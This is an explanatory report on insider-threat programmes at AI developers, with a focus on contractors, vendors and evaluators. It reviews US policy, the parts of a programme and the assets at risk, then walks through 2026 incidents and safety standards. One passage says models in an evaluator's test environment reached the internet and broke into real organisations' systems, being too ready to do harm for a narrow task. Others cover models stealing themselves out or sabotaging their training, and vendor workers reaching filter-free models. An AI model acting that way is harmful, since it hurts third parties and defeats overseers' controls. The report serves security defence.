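# Insider-threat programmes at AI companies that cover contractors, vendors and remote workers

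## What is an insider-threat programme, and who counts as an insider at an AI company?

An insider-threat programme is an institution's organised effort to prevent, detect and respond to harm done through access it has granted. It has an owner, written rules, sources of data and procedures for acting on that data. The best-documented programmes belong to the US government, which built them to protect classified files. Companies that develop large AI models also have reasons to run one. A trained model is a set of files that somebody can copy, and the people who can reach those files, or shape what goes into them, include many who are not the developer's employees. Freelance engineers write code, outside firms recruit large numbers of people to produce training data, independent evaluators test models before release, and other companies often own the data centres.

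In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, regardless of who employs them. Insider threat is the possibility that this access causes harm because the insider intends it or is careless, or because someone else has taken control of the insider's account.

### Access as the test

The main official definitions of an insider are based on access. *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), a collection from the US National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), includes the national policy, which defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource". The policy also defines "employee" broadly, to include consultants, commercial contractors, all their subcontractors, and anyone else who acts on an agency's behalf.

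*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has an even broader definition. It includes people who had access in the past, and it counts knowledge as well as access, so an engineer who left last year and remembers how the product works is still an insider. CISA lists contractors, vendors, custodians and repair people among those who might hold a badge.

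Some specialists dislike defining insiders by access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reserve the word "insider" for a person who breaks an organisation's trust and does something that could harm it. The UK government's authority on personnel security long used a similar definition, then switched in 2023 to one based on access. Martin and Mercer object that the new wording makes everyone an insider, and they have a point about ordinary usage. But a company can list the people with access, count them and decide what each may reach before anything has gone wrong, whereas it can't list in advance the people who will betray it. The betrayal definition also doesn't clearly cover accidents, such as someone leaving a laptop on a train. Access is the more useful test for a programme that has to include contractors, and it doesn't imply suspicion of anyone.

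### Four ways an insider's access does harm

A malicious insider deliberately misuses legitimate access. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence to a hostile state and went undetected for decades. Hanssen was on staff, but two of the six well-known American cases in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) involve people who worked for contractors, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin. The paper chose the six cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often contractors do harm compared with staff. Sometimes an outsider recruits the insider, which CISA calls a collusive threat.

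Careless insiders intend no harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, from accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. At an AI company, a careless contractor might paste confidential training instructions into a public website to get help with the formatting.

In the third case, an outsider takes over the account. Suppose an attacker sends a data vendor's worker a convincing copy of the login page, collects the password and signs in. The worker has only been tricked, and the attacker's activity appears in the company's logs as a legitimate user's. CISA classes the click on the bad link as an accident, which is fair, but the attack that follows is deliberate and comes from a stranger. The right first step is to shut the account and help its owner.

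An impostor gets hired under a false identity, as North Korean technology workers have done for remote jobs at US companies. The impostor's account works normally because the company authorised it, but the company is mistaken about who it hired.

These cases call for different remedies. Training helps against carelessness but not against a spy, and a background check on a borrowed name may find no problems. Yet the cases can look alike in the logs. Rex Booth, SailPoint's security chief, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when legitimate credentials are used, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether the cause is malice, a mistake or a compromised account. SailPoint sells identity software and benefits from this concern, but his point holds because logs record what an account did without showing who used it or why.

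CISA also has a category for contractors and vendors, called "third-party threats". It defines this category by a person's contract and the others by what went wrong, so a contractor can also be the insider in any of the four cases above.

### How US government programmes came to cover contractors

The US government's insider-threat programme began after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, leaked classified reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks. According to a 2011 White House fact sheet, a committee formed after the leak proposed the new structure. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. It required every agency with classified computer networks to name a senior official, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. The order's policies were to cover all users of those networks, "including contractors and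 others" with access.

The task force that the order created then wrote the details, and the national policy and minimum standards followed on 21 November 2012, binding government agencies. An agency's programme covered a contractor's worker who logged on to a classified government network, but the standards did not require the contracting firm to run its own programme.

That changed after 16 September 2013, when Aaron Alexis, who worked for a subcontractor, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. *Insider Threat*, a page from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), describes the new rules for industry as a response to the shooting. On 18 May 2016 the Department of Defense amended its security manual for companies that hold classified information. According to the *Industrial Security Letter* (2016) from the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, each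 company had until 30 November 2016 to put a written plan in place. It also had to appoint a senior official with real authority who was a US citizen and an employee, train its cleared workers, monitor its classified systems and inspect itself every year.

As of July 2026, the federal regulation in eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* still requires contractors to "gather, integrate, and report" information that points to an insider threat. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) restated the minimum requirements in May.

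This extension is narrow because the 2016 letter defines insiders as cleared contractor personnel, meaning people with a security clearance. An uncleared cleaner with a badge is therefore outside the contractor's programme, even though CISA's definition includes them. The rule also binds only companies that the government has cleared to hold secrets. An AI developer with such a clearance must run a programme for its cleared staff, but the rule does not cover the people who rate its chatbot's answers. The two-layer arrangement does carry over, with the host monitoring its own systems and the supplier responsible for its own people.

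### The parts of a programme

NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for agencies building a programme from scratch, follows the headings of the 2012 standards: senior officials, programme staff, access to information, training, monitoring, and analysis and response. An AI company needs a longer list, because government agencies could rely on existing classification markings to show them what to protect and on the clearance system to screen their people.

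An insider-threat programme first needs an owner. Under the 2012 standards, the head of each agency names a senior official who oversees the programme, recommends its resources and reports every year on accomplishments, risks and obstacles. That official must also work with the agency's lawyers and its privacy and civil-liberties officers. One office rarely holds all the relevant knowledge, so CISA's January 2026 guidance treats a multidisciplinary team as a critical part of a programme, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. If the programme covers contractors, someone from purchasing belongs on that team, since that department usually knows which vendors the company uses.

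The company next needs a list of what to protect. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* makes this its first practice, ahead of setting up a formal programme. *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), also from Carnegie Mellon, sets the goal of reducing insider risks to critical assets "to acceptable levels". That goal depends on the list, because without it nobody can say which risks count or what level of them the company has accepted.

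Screening means checking people's identities and whether anything in their past affects how far they can be trusted, both before they get access and at intervals afterwards. The US policy calls for continued evaluation using background investigations, foreign travel and contacts, financial disclosures and, for some posts, a polygraph. A private company can lawfully obtain only some of this information about its own staff, and it may have only the vendor's word about a vendor's staff.

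Access control determines what each person can open. It follows the rule of least privilege, which gives people only the access their current task needs. A company applies this rule by sorting people into access tiers, which are groups defined by what they can reach. Access control depends less on guessing at motives than any other part of the programme, because a file that an account cannot open is safe from that account whether its user is a spy, a careless worker, a thief with a stolen password or an impostor.

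Training and reporting channels help workers recognise and report possible insider threats. Agencies must train cleared employees within 30 days of their start and every year after that. The training must cover how adversaries recruit insiders, which behaviour should cause concern and how to report it. The rule for industry is stricter and requires training before any access to classified information. Agencies must also provide a secure electronic way to report. A vendor's workers need such a channel more than most, because their immediate supervisor works for a firm that may not want its client to hear about a problem.

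Monitoring means collecting records of what accounts do and searching them for signs of misuse. The 2012 standards require the technical means to do this on every classified network, a signed acknowledgement from each cleared employee, warning banners on screen, and limits on who may see the results. If somebody else runs the network, the agency must have an agreement that sets out how the provider will spot and report suspicious behaviour. An AI developer that rents computing from a cloud company is in much the same position as such an agency.

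Logs show little on their own, so the standards also give the programme's staff access to disciplinary, payroll, door-entry and travel records. A large download at midnight is more suspicious if the person resigned that morning. The staff cannot combine logs with personnel records in this way for a vendor's worker, because the AI company holds the logs and the vendor holds the personnel file.

Investigation and response begin with a preliminary review, which may end the matter or refer it to security, an inspector general or the police. Under the standards, one office should manage all such inquiries, document each one and resolve them promptly. Here too, the employer has powers that the client lacks. Federal investigators can require a defence contractor to arrange private interviews with its employees and hand over personnel and security records. An AI company has only the rights in its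 contract with its data vendor, though it can always cut off the account.

The last part is offboarding, which means ending access and recovering equipment when the work ends. The 2012 standards have no heading for it, and the closest requirement in the procedures for industry is to debrief cleared employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported that CISA's September 2026 revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* added material on departures that go badly and on remote and hybrid work. An employee's departure normally triggers a process in the personnel department, but when a staffing agency moves a temporary worker to another client, the AI company may not be told, and the account may stay open.

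### What an AI developer has to protect

The first item on an AI developer's list is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain that stealing weights differs from other misuse because it takes the model out of the developer's control entirely. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards and train away its refusals. They say a developer should also report who has access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

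Insiders can also misuse unreleased models, since developers use their newest systems internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. This period was about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Permission to send such a model questions may be enough for an insider to do harm with it, without stealing it.

Some internal versions also lack the safety filters of the public product. Developers keep these "helpful-only" versions for tests, such as measuring how much a model could help with a virology task if it never refused. A person with access to one can seek that kind of help without first having to defeat the safeguards that a member of the public would face.

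Training data and methods need protection from both competitors who want to read them and saboteurs who want to change them. Delaney and colleagues describe how an insider could poison the data, the practice environments in which a model learns, or the tests that measure its safety, and they warn that the effects could build up over time and be hard to detect. Keeping the data secret would not prevent this, because a worker allowed to see only a small part of it can still add bad entries.

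The last item is know-how, meaning knowledge of which approaches work, which ones failed at great expense, and where security is weak. It is largely in people's heads, so no system can revoke it on a contractor's final day. The only real control is to decide beforehand who learns what.

### The people it does not employ

Security researchers have long treated outside suppliers as a distinct source of insiders. CERT's *Conclusion and Miscellaneous Issues*, a chapter in a guide by Carnegie Mellon's insider-threat specialists, uses the term "trusted business partner" for any outside organisation or individual whose contracted service requires authorised access to assets such as proprietary data and critical files. In an earlier report, CERT used a database of hundreds of real insider cases to study those in which the insider worked for such a partner. At an AI developer, the category includes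 people with very little in common.

| Kind of non-employee | Who engages them | What they typically reach |
|---|---|---|
| Directly hired contractors | The AI company itself | Often the same code, documents and internal models as the staff beside them |
| Agency staff | A staffing agency | Office systems, internal messages and support tools; engineering systems in some posts |
| Vendor workers who produce or rate training data | A data vendor, often on a freelance basis | Task instructions, answers from unreleased models, and the training data that they write |
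| Outside evaluators | A research body or a security firm | Unreleased models, sometimes with safety filters reduced |
| Cloud and data-centre staff | The provider that owns the machines | The hardware, storage and networks on which weights sit |
| Cleaners and guards | A facilities or security firm | Rooms, screens, paper and unattended devices; for guards, the door controls too |

The right-hand column is based on the nature of the work, and a given company may differ from it. Outsiders can seldom check because developers do not routinely publish access figures. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each tier of access, and how many can use model versions with reduced filters. They acknowledge that some of their insider-threat recommendations go beyond current industry practice.

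Evaluators probably have the most sensitive access for the shortest time. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its public release. Data workers are numerous and have shallow access, but they produce what a model learns from, so they are fairly well placed to tamper with it, though badly placed to steal it. That is a sounder reason for concern than their pay or values. Martin and Mercer remark that the people who fine-tune AI systems tend to be poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown", but low pay is no evidence of disloyalty, and a company seldom knows the values of its salaried engineers either. A data-centre technician is better placed to steal a model than to tamper with it, because they may handle the drive that holds the weights but never see a prompt or a training example.

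The type of contract is a poor guide to the risk a worker poses. A contractor who edits the company's job advertisements and one who maintains its training code have identical paperwork, but a single "contractor" policy for both would either restrict the first needlessly or the second too little.

AI agents also make it harder to say who counts as an insider. An agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own once a user has given it a goal. One that runs under a contractor's account can open anything that account has access to, and can work faster and for longer than any person, while the logs may show only the contractor's name. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a model with authorised access is itself an insider, which current programmes miss because most of their definitions use the word "person" or "personnel". Martin and Mercer propose replacing "person" with "entity" in their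 own definition.

AI models are only partly comparable to human insiders. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, but much of their evidence comes from controlled tests, which they acknowledge may not predict behaviour in real use. An agent also has no travel history or finances to screen. Access limits, monitoring and a quick way to withdraw permissions do apply to agents, provided that each agent has its own identity in the logs and a named person responsible for it.

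## What have incidents shown about contractors and vendors with inside access?

Few incidents involving outsiders' access at AI developers are public, and most date from 2026. A contractor's account reportedly gave strangers access to a restricted model. Thieves broke into a data vendor that served several rival developers. An evaluator's test environment stayed connected to the internet when it should have been isolated. Only the first involves workers who knowingly exceeded their permissions, and in all three the developer seems to have learned of the problem late or from someone else.

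### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

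Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly. The story relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who feared reprisal and asked not to be named. The group also supported its claim with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

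One member of the forum reportedly worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, that person's credentials opened a computer system that Anthropic reserves for its vendors. The group then guessed where the model was. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, it based the guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the data vendor Mercor.

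The contractor had real permission to be in the vendor system, but apparently none to use Mythos. If the published accounts are right, Anthropic was relying on people not knowing where the model was, when the system should have checked whether each account could use it. A system that checks every account against every model is an architecture, and it would make a correct guess about a model's location much less useful. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, was therefore too sweeping when he told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture".

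Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it works with a small number of vendors to develop its models, and that it had detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Anthropic made this early statement within about a day of the story, and did not say whether unauthorized people had used the model.

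The group's behaviour may partly explain why Anthropic didn't stop it sooner. Its members avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to avoid attracting attention, and said they were motivated by curiosity, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Harmless questions from a stranger using a contractor's account look much like a contractor's normal work. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access.

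Accounts differ on when the access began. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* gives 10 April and calls it launch day, but Anthropic's announcement (2026) is dated 7 April. Bloomberg's source placed the first access on the day of the announcement, and Tech Brew (2026) reports that the group also gave 7 April. The better date is 7 April, although it depends on the word of the people involved.

Anthropic published its own findings later in the year, in one of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company received an outside tip in April. It then confirmed that a handful of people working for its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos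 Preview, and could get in this way for several weeks.

The press and Anthropic are probably describing the same incident, since the month, the model and the vendor setting all match. However, the press described one contractor at an evaluation firm whose own credentials worked, whereas Anthropic described several contractors at data-labelling vendors and a key they should not have had. The press story relied on one anonymous source and could easily have got such details wrong, or two groups could have gained access in the same month. Either way, Anthropic has confirmed that vendor workers used Mythos Preview without permission. The link to Mercor, the group's harmless intentions and its claim to have reached other unreleased models come only from the press reports.

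The misconduct happened on what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms, where vendor workers rate and correct a model's answers. Anthropic had run 133 million of these workers' conversations with its bioweapons filters switched off. It also admitted in the Risk Report that its first such report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low. The omission matters more than the misconduct of a few contractors, because a company can't assess the risk from a system it didn't consider.

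The people who got in reportedly did not go through any of the companies invited to Project Glasswing, so a register of everyone the project had approved would not have contained them. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the invited companies probably had access. He may be right about the odds, but his explanation doesn't account for the reported route.

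### A data vendor shared by rivals

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In the spring of 2026, it suffered a breach that seems to have required no misconduct by its workers.

The attack began two steps away from the company, when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Through Trivy, the group obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. In late March the group used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, which stayed available for roughly 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Hidden code in these versions collected passwords, keys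 and cloud credentials from the computers that ran them and sent everything to the attackers.

Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and said outside forensic investigators were at work. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. The stolen files may also include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, and this has already led to a lawsuit.

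Mercor's customers had a different worry, which was that competitors might learn how they train their models. A data vendor knows which examples a developer wants, how the developer tells workers to label them and, to some extent, what the developer is trying to teach its next model. Nobody has publicly established how much of this information leaked, but the Mythos affair offers a little indirect evidence. If the forum group did learn about Anthropic's practices from Mercor's stolen files, then some client information got out and somebody used it within about two weeks.

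Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and made no public comment. OpenAI said it was investigating but didn't pause its projects. It is unclear whether Anthropic investigated, because The Next Web's opening summary mentions an investigation at the company, while the article itself reports that Anthropic had not commented publicly. A pause such as Meta's stops further secrets from reaching a vendor whose systems may still be unsafe, but it doesn't protect the secrets already taken, and it leaves the developer without the training data it was waiting for.

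Mercor held its clients' information with their permission, so whoever controlled its servers had an insider's position at several AI companies at once. The case is awkward for an insider-threat programme because vetting all of Mercor's specialists and training them to spot suspicious emails would have made no difference. Each client could have limited the damage only beforehand, by restricting how much it shared with Mercor and how long Mercor could keep it.

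### An evaluator's open connection

Irregular, an outside firm, tests Anthropic's models for hacking ability. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had three times reached the internet from Irregular's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems, first in April. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access. A letter signed by 22 members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) summarises Anthropic's explanation that a "misunderstanding" between the two companies had left the environment connected.

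The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as such tests require. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a separate one at the UK's AI Security Institute, partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models being too ready to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The facts of the three intrusions come from Anthropic, so there is little reason to doubt that they happened. It is less clear who should have noticed them. The members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had verified its partner's environment, why Irregular had failed to detect the incidents, and whether Anthropic had found them only when it reviewed its records after a disclosure by OpenAI. These are questions, not findings, but more than three months passed between the first intrusion and the announcement.

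The evidence so far points to carelessness, with no sign that anyone at Irregular meant harm. The same mistake would have mattered less with human testers, who might not have noticed the connection or would have known not to attack strangers through it. An evaluator that handles models without safeguards therefore needs a more reliable test environment than it would need to guard against its own staff alone, and the developer needs some way to check that environment.

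### Bribery at a support vendor

The best-documented example of bribery comes from outside AI. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses outside firms for part of its customer support, and their agents need to see customers' records to do the job. In May 2025 Coinbase told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that criminals had paid several support workers outside the United States to copy such records. The criminals wanted names, addresses and account details so they could pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their money.

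On 11 May the extortionists emailed Coinbase and demanded $20 million for their silence. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information about them. It estimated that the breach would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. It told the attorney general of Maine that the breach began on 26 December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. Reuters later identified one of the vendors as TaskUs, where a worker in Indore, India, had reportedly photographed a work screen with a personal phone. TaskUs confirmed that it had dismissed two employees for illegally accessing a client's information.

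In the months before the demand, Coinbase's monitoring caught individual support workers looking at data they had no business need to see, and the company removed them. Coinbase did not conclude that these cases belonged to one campaign until the email arrived. One agent who looks up too many customers seems like a disciplinary matter, but several who do so within a few months may be paid by the same people, so somebody has to be able to compare the cases. That is harder when the agents work for a vendor, which may treat each dismissal as an internal matter.

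The criminals could approach many agents and needed only a few to accept a bribe, so even a very loyal workforce would not have been safe. Data workers at AI vendors could be offered similar bribes. Personal financial data has a ready criminal market, though, whereas labelling instructions interest a handful of competitors and perhaps some governments. Access to a restricted model is probably easier to sell than the instructions, since many more people would know how to use it.

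### Employees, former employees and interns

The vendor cases might suggest that outsiders are the weak point. The cases involving a company's own people are at least as serious.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, worked on the systems that run AI programs across the company's data centres. According to US prosecutors, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than a thousand over about a year. Ding pasted the contents into a note-taking program on a company laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped the uploads escape detection. Meanwhile, Ding was secretly working with technology companies in China and founded one of them.

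In December 2023, Google detected an upload by Ding, one of its engineers. Ding told an investigator that the files were only a record of past work, and signed a statement promising that no copies remained. A few weeks later, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched Ding's network history and found the thousand files uploaded earlier. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, so the main facts have been tested at trial. Google missed the main theft for a year and a half even though it owned the laptop, the network and the logs, and could question Ding directly.

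There is also a less certain example of sabotage. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. The statement followed online rumours that the interference had affected thousands of processors and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial models were not affected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The extent of the damage is known mainly from ByteDance, which had good reason to play it down. Interns are temporary employees rather than contractors, but a contractor who could alter training jobs would be just as dangerous.

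Prosecutors charged an engineer at OpenAI with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The engineer was arrested on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI dismissed them.

Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, see the case as a reason to tighten controls on what employees can reach. Tighter file permissions would not stop a microphone, which picks up whatever people say in the room, including things that the person who planted it has no permission to read. That person only needs to get into the room, as cleaners, caterers and visiting suppliers often can. Searching meeting rooms for hidden microphones protects a company against all of them.

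In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 10 July 2026, Apple alleges that an iPhone engineer who left for OpenAI's hardware division kept a company laptop and knew of a software bug that still gave access to the servers where Apple stores confidential documents. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," the engineer allegedly wrote to a colleague who was still at Apple. Gurman (2026) reports in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* that, according to the complaint, the engineer then downloaded hardware designs, manufacturing details and testing procedures while working for OpenAI. The colleague allegedly helped to obtain more through another laptop, and later joined OpenAI as well.

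Gurman doesn't explain how Apple found out. OpenAI responded that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", and the main employees named in the suit did not respond to his requests for comment. If Apple's version is accurate, nobody recovered the laptop, the bug got around whatever Apple did to end the engineer's access, and a friend inside Apple could have supplied documents even without those two failures. Each of these could happen with a contractor. The friend is probably the hardest to guard against, because people who have worked together stay in touch regardless of who paid them.

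The staff cases involve deeper access than the vendor cases. Ding could read the designs of Google's AI infrastructure, and the ByteDance intern could disrupt training. The contractors in the Mythos affair could use a model, but nobody has reported that they could copy it. Nobody has established that a leading model's weights were stolen in any of these cases. A programme that concentrated on contractors because of the events of 2026 would watch the larger group but neglect the staff who can do the most damage.

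### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The available figures do not quite measure the share of insider incidents that involve contractors or business partners. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2025, one of the largest annual collections, found third-party involvement in 30 percent of breaches, twice the share of the year before. But its definition of involvement includes attacks through flaws in a supplier's software, so it would cover the Mercor breach and many others in which no vendor's worker had inside access.

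Verizon groups independent contractors with employees and interns as internal actors, and puts outsourced support firms in a separate group for partners. Neither group's figure shows the contractors' share. The Carnegie Mellon collection of insider cases identifies business partners separately, but its researchers worked largely from court records and other public documents, so a share calculated from it describes the cases that reached a court or the press.

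Even a reliable share would not be a rate. The number of cases that the public hears about depends on four things:

published cases = people with access × harmful acts per person × chance that someone notices × chance that the case becomes public

A company deciding whether contractors are riskier than staff wants to know the second term, but it can't work that out from the published cases unless it also knows the other three.

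Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees and 8,000 vendor workers, and the public knows of two incidents in each group. Vendor workers then account for half of the known incidents, but their rate per person is a quarter of the employees' rate, at one incident per 4,000 people against one per 1,000. Now suppose the company notices half of the harmful acts by employees but only an eighth of those by vendor workers, because it cannot see their records, and that everything it notices becomes public. The true totals are then four and sixteen, or one harmful act per 500 people in both groups. The same four public incidents are therefore consistent with vendor workers being more dangerous than employees, less dangerous or equally dangerous, depending on detection rates that nobody has measured.

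The chance that an incident becomes public varies just as much. Coinbase was obliged to inform its shareholders and customers. Ding's conduct became public because prosecutors charged him, and the ByteDance intern's because of online gossip. The forum users demonstrated Mythos to a reporter. A labelling worker who opens the wrong project and quietly loses the account leaves no public trace, and neither does a remote worker hired under a false name who hasn't been discovered. The developers hold most of the missing numbers, namely how many people have each kind of access and how many incidents ended without an announcement, though they cannot count incidents they never noticed.

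## What do standards, laws and companies' own commitments say about contractors?

Most of the documents that ask AI developers to guard against insiders either name only employees or leave the word "insider" undefined. The European Union's code of practice names contractors, but its provision on background checks covers only those who could access a model's weights. Whether a rule covers contractors often depends on whether it concerns people or systems. A rule that every request to a model must be logged covers a vendor's workers even if it doesn't mention them, but a rule that employees must pass a background check does not.

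### RAND's five security levels

A common yardstick for the protection of model weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists, only two of them experts on insider threats, and described five security levels. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
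- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever is easiest.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND thought that nobody could reach this level in 2024.

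For each level, RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum, in addition to those for the levels below. The lists are a guide for security teams, and nobody can be certified against them. They cover only theft of the weights, so they do little to protect against a worker who poisons training data or misuses a model.

RAND's security levels first address insiders at level 3 (SL3). RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but it did not design SL2 to stop them. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could therefore meet that recommendation and still have no defence against insiders.

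At SL3, "background checks are conducted for all employees", and employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. The company also trains employees to report suspicious behaviour and warns them of the consequences of a breach. None of these requirements mentions contractors. Vendors fall under a separate supply-chain heading, which requires any provider whose "employees, code, or services" could reach sensitive material to have security "commensurate with that of the organization".

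This wording leaves it unclear whether several kinds of worker must be checked. An engineer from a staffing agency is not on the developer's payroll, so a check on all employees need not include them. The agency is a supplier and ought to have commensurate security, but it can protect its own systems well and still know very little about the engineer. The supplier requirement fits a self-employed contractor even less well, because the developer would have to treat one person as a supplier and assess that person's "security". At a data vendor, commensurate security presumably includes background checks on the vendor's employees, but many of the people who do the work are freelancers. There could therefore be workers whom neither the developer nor the vendor has a clear duty to check.

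RAND probably didn't intend this. It tells companies to build their SL3 programme on CISA's guide, and CISA counts contractors as insiders. SL3 also calls for the measures in SP 800-171, a US standard for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. That standard requires companies to screen "individuals" before giving them access. At SL4 the programme must match the national insider-threat policy, whose definition of "employee" includes contractors and subcontractors. A security team will therefore screen contractors if it follows up these references, but may not if it relies only on RAND's own text. When a company claims to meet SL3, it is worth asking whether its screening covers contractors.

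SL4 has two tiers of personnel security. The first applies the national policy to "any employees with access to internal organization resources". The second is for people with direct access to the weights, and RAND models it on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND concedes that it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, though at least some deter misconduct.

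At SL4, companies must have a clear policy that third parties "are never allowed access to weights". SL3 already bars third-party services from accessing them and limits how many people may have access. These rules are hard to reconcile with rented data centres, and RAND suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4's requirements for isolation. RAND also doesn't define "third party". If the term includes the agency engineer, a developer at SL4 must hire that person or move them to other work. If it doesn't, the engineer is part of the workforce and should be screened in the same way as staff. Either rule would work, but the developer has to choose one and write it down.

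One SL3 measure covers contractors, although it doesn't mention any kind of worker. Under this measure, sufficiently capable models should have no separate access route that avoids the usual monitoring and limits, which include blocking questions about dangerous content. Anthropic's human feedback platforms were such a route, because vendor workers used models there with the bioweapons filters off. A company that had checked every route to its models against this measure would have found the problem, regardless of who was using the platform.

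### The EU's code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in summer 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

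Appendix 4.4 of that chapter contains the insider-threat terms. Signatories must check the backgrounds of "employees and contractors that have or might reasonably obtain" the ability to read or alter the parameters of unreleased models, or to get into the systems that control access to those parameters. Signatories must also provide training on how to recognise and report insider threats, isolate models so they can't copy themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering. The last two are included because the appendix also treats a model that steals itself or sabotages its own training as an insider threat.

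Other parts of the code are worded to cover any kind of worker. Signatories explicitly authorise each person who needs access to the parameters and review the list of authorised people at least every six months. They also validate their insider-threat measures through "periodic personnel integrity testing". A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so a company that can't lawfully run background checks in some country has to find a substitute.

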